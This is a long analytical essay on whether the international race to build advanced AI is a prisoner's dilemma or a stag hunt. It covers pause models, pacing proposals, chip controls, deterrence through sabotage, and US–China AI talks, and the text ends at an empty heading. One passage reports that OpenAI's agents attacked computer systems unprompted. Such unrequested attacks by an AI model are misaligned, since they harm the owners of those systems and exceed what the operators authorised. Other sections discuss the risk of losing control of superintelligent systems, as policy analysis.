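In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) started with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revised its payoffs in three steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
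|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They argue that racing is dangerous even if engineers can make AI do exactly what its owners want, because the owners could misuse it, or a rival could start a war to stop them from getting it. Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a model dangerous helps little if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

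After the first two changes, a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back. The game becomes a stag hunt only with the last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that states could reduce the dangers together, for example by sharing safety research. Someone who doubts that rivals can cooperate that well has no reason to accept the new payoff.

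Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in almost all economically relevant work. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance that its system will cause a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe.

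Let *d* be the risk a racer accepts, *W* the share of the prize that the loser misses, and σ the uncertainty about who will win. For two equally capable states, a mutual pause is stable if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*d*/σ))/(2*d*) − 1,

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A state should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (1 − *d*)*W*(e^(*d*/σ) − 1)/(2*d*) − 1.

These formulas give the following thresholds for the cases that Roussel and colleagues chart.

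| Case | *C* needed for a stable mutual pause | *C* needed to pause against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent, outcome fairly predictable (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. In the first case, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but a state should pause alone only once a catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad.

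If one state is ahead, the leader becomes more cautious and the follower more reckless. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both chose the same policy, and the other values are the same as in the first row. The leader should pause even against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the follower should join a mutual pause only once *C* exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it.

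However, when both states "pause" in this model, one of them still wins the race to superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. This makes restraint look more attractive than it would be under a real moratorium, when nobody would have the technology and researchers might never learn how to make it safe.

### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. The heads of several rival companies soon said they supported the idea. It isn't clear from these statements which game the companies are playing, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also want their rivals to slow down.

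That month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when firms interested only in profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each of two firms can change its speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but slower than a firm at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

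Suppose that developing at full speed adds 40 percentage points a year to the growth of a firm's profits, and a rival at full speed takes away 30. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year until a disaster happens, compared with 5 per cent and no risk if both keep pace with safety research. Slowing down together is worthwhile if racing carries a risk above 5 per cent a year. But a leading firm that slowed to half speed while its rival kept racing would lose 20 percentage points of growth, so racing remains stable until the risk exceeds 20 per cent.

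| Yearly risk from racing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | Both firms prefer a joint race |
| 5 to 20 per cent | Slowing down together and racing are both stable |
| Above 20 per cent | Slowing down together is stable and endless racing isn't |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. No range resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond before falling far behind. Faster safety research also helps. If it advanced at 90 per cent of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 1 and 4 per cent, because the firms would give up less by keeping pace with it.

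Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Firms that also cared about everyone else would slow down at lower levels of risk. But in the model, safety research advances at the same rate however little the firms spend on it. A real company in a race could take researchers and computing power away from safety, and then slowing down would not be enough.

### What rivals know about each other

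Knowing more about a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams knew nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster in a race between two teams.

| What the teams know | Skill matters more, high enmity (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | Haste matters more, lower enmity (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
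| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. A leader that learns of a close rival has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing can base its decision only on the average case. But once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals can lower the risk, as in the right-hand column. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's strength cuts corners in case the rival is slightly stronger. If it knew it was well ahead, it could be careful.

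Companies often use their best models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late. When Fudenberg and Koh added such a delay, it became harder for firms to slow down together, because a firm that cheated could build a lasting lead before anyone responded. In the example above, with firms that discount the future by 15 per cent a year, mutual restraint survives a delay of up to about eight months if racing carries a 6 per cent yearly risk, and of more than three years if the risk is 10 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

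*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model in which a firm that stops can't start again, adds the effect of trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever. Very poor monitoring can also make endless racing stable, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time to stop too.

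The models give different results on whether information helps, partly because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions only once, so they can use what they learn to compete but not to reward a rival's restraint. Information is more likely to help when rivals can respond to each other's behaviour, and when it shows whether a rival has slowed down as well as how close behind that rival is.

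### The prize and second place

A larger prize makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely, and a worse disaster makes it less likely. In the worked example, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster reaches 25 per cent. If the payoff from racing alone were 200 instead of 100, that threshold would be 50 per cent. If the payoff from a disaster were −900 instead of −100, it would be 5 per cent.

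Some models assume payoffs that almost guarantee a race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula includes no loss from a disaster, so a country that slows down alone can only become less secure. The model assumes that governments care only about relative power, so it can't be evidence that they do.

The effect of making second place worse depends on whether someone still loses when both countries hold back. In the worked example, nobody wins if both hold back. Fear of losing then means that each country needs more trust in its rival before it will hold back, but it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model, a cautious race still has a winner and a loser, so a worse second place gives each country more reason to accelerate even if its rival is cautious. An agreement only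 to proceed carefully wouldn't reduce that temptation, but one that gave every member a share of the benefits would.

Second place may be worth a good deal for ordinary uses of AI. Open-weight models have recently matched newly released capabilities within a few months, so a country that is behind can soon have similar tools for its hospitals and factories. But second place may be worth very little if a short lead allows the winner to disarm its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a single step in capability would allow this, and think the winner might need to be many steps ahead.

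### Beliefs about the danger

States may disagree about the risk of disaster, and each acts on its own estimate. Suppose A thinks the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and B thinks it is 40 per cent. B would hold back if it were confident that A would too. But A gains by racing whatever B does, so B's best reply is to race as well. Both still prefer mutual restraint to a joint race. One optimistic state is therefore enough to make an agreement depend on enforcement, even if every other state thinks the risk is high.

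A shared estimate of the risk doesn't settle the matter either. Roussel and colleagues report that researchers' median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In the worked example, that risk produces a prisoner's dilemma if a disaster is as bad as a lone victory is good, but a stag hunt if the disaster is 20 times as bad. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

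Believing that AI is dangerous can also encourage a state to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that all players learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate. If players instead chose how much to spend on safety research, some projects would be more dangerous than others. A government that thought its own project was the safest might then try to win in order to prevent a disaster, and its rival might reason the same way.

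Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England and new government safety institutes as evidence that fear is rising. These show that many researchers and voters are worried, but they are weaker evidence of what leaders would give up to reduce the danger. One of their examples, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, lasted only until January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked it.

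People may also respond more to their rivals than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

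Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices. But in the fullest statistical models, an unsafe choice by one player nearly doubled the odds that the other would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was weaker.

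The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Each player also risked only a private setback, whereas in Milinski's climate games everyone could lose together, and a higher risk made groups more likely to cooperate. Still, this experiment's result matches the follower's behaviour in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and it suggests that a warning about AI may do little to restrain a government that has just seen its rival move ahead.

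### Companies, many uses and gradual choices

Companies build most frontier AI, but the RAND model assumes that governments decide how fast it is developed. A government could use the law to stop a race among its own companies, but it may not want to if it is racing another country. A president facing an election may also prefer quick economic gains to a long-term agreement. Roussel and colleagues call these situations nested games, because the players inside each country have their own interests, which a two-player payoff table leaves out.

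More players usually make restraint harder. In the worked example with a 30 per cent risk, a player has to be 78 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If it had five rivals deciding independently, each would have to be about 95 per cent likely to hold back for the player to be just as sure that all of them would. But Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than haste and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners.

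AI also has many uses, so it lacks the single finishing line of a race. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on putting models to use. If so, each could succeed at what it values most without defeating the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open. The companies' later calls to slow down make it harder to argue that companies are not racing, but they don't show whether governments are.

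Most choices about AI are also matters of degree. A government can fund more safety research, delay one release or limit one kind of training without stopping everything. In the model of pacing, firms can slow down together and adjust as they watch each other, which may be easier to sustain than a single decision to stop. But small steps are harder to judge. A rival can see that a data centre has closed, but may not be able to tell whether a company has cut its safety testing by a tenth.

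### The missing measurements

Governments can't use these models to work out which game they are in, because nobody has measured the inputs that decide the answer. There is no record of past superintelligence projects from which to calculate the chance of disaster, and governments don't publish how many years of military superiority they would give up for a slightly safer world. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15 per cent risk after looking at surveys in which researchers disagreed widely, and they acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain. If a racer accepts a 5 per cent risk instead, then under their formula equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause only when a catastrophe is at least 2.9 times as bad as victory is good, compared with 1.6 times at 15 per cent.

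The models are more useful for working out what a claim about the race implies. In the worked example, a person who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma and thinks disaster has a 10 per cent chance must also think that the harm from disaster would be less than four times the benefit of winning alone. Many people who use the label also say that AI could cause human extinction, and few of them would accept that comparison.

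## Would winning the race or deterring rivals be safer than an agreement?

A government that doubts its rivals will restrain themselves can try to stay ahead of them. It can also threaten to disable any AI project that would let one of them dominate. Supporters of each strategy think it is safer than relying on promises nobody can enforce.

### A coalition that leads

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the fullest case for staying ahead in a series of essays in 2026. In January's *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considered an AI system equal to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. A government that owned such a system could read everyone's messages and command armies of drones without relying on soldiers who might refuse orders. Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect other countries. If each generation of AI helps build the next, a small lead could grow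 until nobody could catch up.

At the time, Amodei thought it was hopeless to try to stop AI or even slow it much. If one company held back, others would soon build the same thing, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on because nobody could make them stop. He proposed slowing only the authoritarian governments, by denying them advanced chips and the machines that make them, so that democracies could use their lead to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably.

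In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition that would do this. Its members would share chips and withhold them from adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, defend each other and refuse to use AI for repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set a target of a 12-to-24-month US lead over China by 2028. It argued that a close race would push companies to release models without enough precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argued that a large lead would give the United States its best chance of productive talks with China and of "favorable terms". The model by Roussel and colleagues supports only half of this argument, because in it a large lead makes the leader more cautious but the follower more reckless.

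By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to persuade authoritarian ones to join. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

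### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose two countries normally progress at the same speed and one is *L* months ahead. If the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed, the rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. By then the leader has made progress that would normally have taken *sL*/(1 − *s*) months. The extra time it has gained is the difference:

*L*/(1 − *s*) − *sL*/(1 − *s*) = *L*.

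A leader that is six months ahead can gain six extra months by stopping completely for six months or by working at half speed for a year, but either choice uses up its lead. To gain a year or two and still be ahead, democracies would need a lead longer than that.

US developers don't seem to have a large lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind. Raschka's comparison of publicly released models put the gap at about three months in December.

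But China's speed partly depends on America's. Chinese developers copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and they train models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If a fraction *d* of the rival's progress comes from following the leader, the rival slows when the leader pauses, and a leader who is *L* months ahead can pause for *L*/(1 − *d*) months before the rival catches up. If *d* is one half, a six-month lead allows a one-year pause.

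Nobody has measured *d*, and a rival that can no longer copy the leader may get better at innovating on its own. Still, ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might shrink it even less, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. If so, the United States could slow down somewhat without waiting for an agreement with China.

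### Do chip controls create a lead?

Companies need chips to train models, test new ideas and serve customers, so a shortage slows all three. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce only 4 per cent as much processing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies have named the chip shortage as one of their main constraints.

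Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Anthropic attributes this to distillation and to gaps in the export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also rent chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover chip sales but not remote use. If Anthropic is right, tighter controls could widen the gap, but the existing ones have not yet produced the lead its strategy depends on.

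Others think the controls don't work. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they had not slowed China down. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state newspaper China Daily made the same argument, citing the success of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3. All these parties have something to gain. Nvidia wants to sell chips, the Chinese government wants to buy them, and Anthropic competes with the companies that would use them. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if China had been free to buy whatever chips it wanted.

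The controls may also speed up China's chip industry by giving its chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that China still can't make advanced memory chips in large numbers or buy the best chipmaking machines. The earlier spending shows that China already wanted its own industry, but the controls could still have sped it up. Lifting them might not undo the effect. Jones notes that Nvidia was under pressure from China in favour of local suppliers even after Washington let it resume some sales.

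Amodei himself expects the controls to hold China back for only a few years, until it makes its own chips. The controls may well widen the gap now but also shorten the time they remain effective. A government that wants to use its lead to bargain would then have to do so within those few years.

### Will the leader slow down?

A lead helps safety only if the leader gives some of it up. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the United States is one to two years ahead in 2028 "and the lead is growing", so it is not giving any of it up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". The same fear of losing a lead helped defeat the proposal to delay the hydrogen bomb test in 1952.

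American companies also race each other, so being ahead of China doesn't give any one of them time to spare. Amodei wants common rules to solve this problem, but he acknowledged in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by trying to lead, Anthropic pushes its competitors to go faster. Anthropic hopes to get them to copy its safety practices, but thezvi points out that a company could also set a good example from second place.

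### The Manhattan trap

Advocates of racing often assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race too dangerous to enter. A nuclear-armed rival would expect to permanently lose its ability to deter an attack if another state won the race, so it might prefer a limited strike on that state's project, even at some risk of nuclear war.

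A state could race without a serious risk of war only in three situations:

- Its rival doesn't realise what is at stake. But then there is no race to win.
- Its rival doesn't know how close the project is to success. This is unlikely, because the project would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
- Its rival thinks it can still win. But then the rival must be close behind, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

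The last point is a direct objection to Amodei's plan. A comfortable lead gives the leader time to be careful, but it also gives the rival a reason to attack before it is too late. Robert Wright also worries that a rival would be tempted to attack.

A race would be dangerous even if it never led to war. If people lost control of a system able to defeat the strongest armies, it would also threaten the state that built it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could end the democracy they had set out to defend.

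Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma", but their payoff table doesn't quite match this. In the table, a state whose rival races gets 2 by holding back and only 1 by racing too, so holding back is always best. Swapping the payoffs for the two outcomes in which only one state races produces the stag hunt they describe. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is low because they value mutual restraint ten times as highly as a joint race. They also describe a case in which racing is safer, where a state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't.

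The likelihood of a first strike is hard to estimate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly attacked, but the players were not risking their lives. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided against it. Israel and the United States did bomb nuclear sites in Syria and Iran, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A race could also lead to war indirectly. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in fighting.

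If AI gives no decisive advantage, a state that is behind has less reason to attack. Anthropic argues that the competition has no finish line. But its CEO, Dario Amodei, has compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. A Chinese official who believed that would have good reason to fear an American lead.

### How the strategy looks from Beijing

Chinese state media reacted to Amodei's September essay as the security dilemma would predict. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Amodei presented the chip controls as protection against a dangerous government, but that government saw them as an attempt to keep it weak.

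Amodei's choice of words may have made this worse. A freelance policy adviser argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat. Gentler language might help with voters, but Beijing would still object to the chip controls.

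Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed coalition can't check what happens in the countries it leaves out, and that those countries have little reason to obey rules they didn't help write. An engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan prefers the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspections cover rivals as well as friends, and wants the United Nations to begin work on verification. This would probably take longer than a pact between allies. Ryan acknowledges that talks on inspections for biological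 weapons collapsed in 2001, but takes this as a reason to start early.

The United States has already begun to build something like Amodei's coalition. The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* describes the Pax Silica Declaration, which American and Japanese representatives signed in December 2025. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* reports that in November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supplies from risks involving China. Both pacts deal with economic security and supply chains, but Amodei's coalition would also have to limit what its own members build.

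### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The other strategy, deterrence, assumes that a rival will not accept losing the race without responding. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects an American crash programme to build superintelligence because it would provoke China. It also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could check that they were complying. It proposes that states deter each other instead.

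A state that made an all-out bid for superintelligence would threaten its rivals with domination if it succeeded and a shared catastrophe if it lost control. The rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it was finished, through anything from secret interference to open attack. A state that expected this would not make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They argue that this standoff is already the default, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.

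| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | An attempt to dominate through AI |
| When the other side responds | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities and armed forces | Its AI project, if the conflict stays limited |
| What the other side must judge | Whether an attack has happened | What a project will be able to do |

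A threat to disable a project is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country. But the threatened state also has less to lose, so it may be more willing to test the threat.

**Can rivals detect a bid for dominance?** A bid for dominance in AI is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion because it may look like ordinary business. The same kind of data centre can serve millions of customers or train the next model, and a country may pull ahead by finding a better method without building anything new. Outsiders learned how quickly OpenAI's pretraining had improved only when the company published its figures. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely partly on spies, but they also expect the threat of an attack to persuade states to accept inspections, since a state that can show its data centres are harmless is less likely to be a target. They suggest, while calling the idea speculative,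 that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, which would protect its other secrets.

**Would anyone carry out the threat?** Suppose a rival's project has a chance *q* of leading to domination or catastrophe, an attack on it would succeed with chance *r*, and the attack would start a major war with chance *w*. If the war would be as bad as the outcome it was meant to prevent, attacking makes sense only when

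*q* × *r* > *w*.

If *q* is 20 per cent and *r* is 50 per cent, the chance of war must be below 10 per cent. Early in a project, *q* may be too low or too uncertain to justify an attack. Later, the danger is clearer, but *r* may have fallen because the project has produced results that would survive elsewhere. The threat is most believable between these stages, if such a period exists and rivals can recognise it.

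Hendrycks and colleagues answer that no state could be confident of protecting its project. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also threaten other targets. However, disabling a project doesn't remove the knowledge behind it, so a state that relies on this strategy may have to attack repeatedly. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear plants around 2010, but Iran continued its programme, and its nuclear sites were bombed in 2025.

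Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to state in advance how they would respond to particular actions, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities and keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. These measures would help, but a state under attack might still not know whether its enemy planned to stop. Large AI projects also sometimes fail by accident, and a government that expected sabotage might blame a rival. Katzke and Futerman add that a state is more likely to attack if it thinks it can keep the fighting limited. Features that make the threat of sabotage believable could therefore also make war more likely.

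### From standoff to agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think states wanting the benefits of more capable AI would accept inspections to reduce the risk of attack. They also want an understanding, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that states will not fortify their largest data centres.

Deterrence of this kind depends on some cooperation from the beginning. Rivals have to agree, at least roughly, on which projects are dangerous and which responses are acceptable. They could do this without a formal treaty, but they would still need to talk. Each would also have to believe that the others would leave it alone if it stayed within the limits, because otherwise it would gain nothing by holding back.

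The Cold War gives mixed evidence on whether a lead produces an agreement. The INF Treaty followed the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, which supports the case for bargaining from strength, although Gorbachev came to power in between, and that may also explain the treaty. But in 1955 Dulles took America's economic strength as a reason to hold out, and in 1970 the American lead in missiles with several warheads produced no deal. The two sides agreed to limit long-range missiles only when they were at rough parity.

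An agreement's terms matter as well as its timing. Amodei's coalition is open to any country that rejects AI-powered repression, but the Chinese government could not meet that condition without changing how it rules. A deal with Beijing would have to be separate and much narrower, perhaps covering only the systems that both governments fear losing control of. The United States signed SALT I without requiring the Soviet Union to become a democracy first.

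## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit anything either of them builds. Other governments have signed declarations, set up a scientific panel and spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons. These agreements commit governments to very different things, and can be ranked on a scale from shared language to enforcement.

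| Rung | What governments commit to | Earlier example | AI agreements at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Stating a common view | Reagan and Gorbachev on nuclear war, 1985 | Summit declarations since 2023; Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024; Shenzhen understanding on military AI, 2026 |
| Talks | Meeting about the problem | SALT talks, from 1969 | US–China dialogue; UN Global Dialogue; autonomous weapons talks |
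| Notice of incidents | Warning each other when something goes wrong | US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | US–China incident channel and Paris Call, both 2026 and so far only promises |
| Limits | Not building or doing something | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None between the United States and China |
| Verified limits | Letting others check | INF Treaty, 1987 | None between the United States and China |
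| Enforcement | Penalties for those who break the rules or stay out | Montreal Protocol, whose members may not trade CFCs with non-members | None between the United States and China |

The ladder measures how much governments have promised, not how much good their promises do. The 1963 hotline has outlasted most arms limitation treaties, even though it didn't limit any weapons.

Some allies have agreed on binding rules. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models sold in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and regulators can fine those that don't. But EU members already share courts and a parliament, so the law is weak evidence of what rivals can agree on.

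The best-known meetings on AI have mostly produced joint statements. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that many of AI's risks are international and need international cooperation (Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The United States didn't sign the joint statement from Paris in February 2025, according to NewsDrum's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI*. India hosted the next summit in February 2026, by which time the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title.

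### The first US–China talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the meeting constructive, according to Xu and Yang's *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Officials from the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate technical AI rules.

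That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was easy to agree on, because neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine. They affirmed the need for human control without promising to maintain it, so the statement counts as shared words. But it resembles the simple limits that Schelling thought enemies could respect, since the two sides don't have to negotiate how much human control of a nuclear launch is enough.

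The official talks then stopped for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this remarkable given how fast AI was advancing and how many incidents it was causing. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described a planned protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state groups.

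### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

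The White House called the U.S.-China talks on AI the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the talks are not only about future systems that would far surpass people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government's account, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

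Neither government gave many details. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026) or which agencies would run the channel (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

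Bessent gave the fullest account of the talks' aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

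Exchanging testing methods could be useful because two governments that run the same tests are more likely to notice the same dangers. Both may keep racing if even one of them thinks AI is safe. However, a government may hesitate to share its best tests if they reveal what its own models can do.

VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

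### What the incident channel would need

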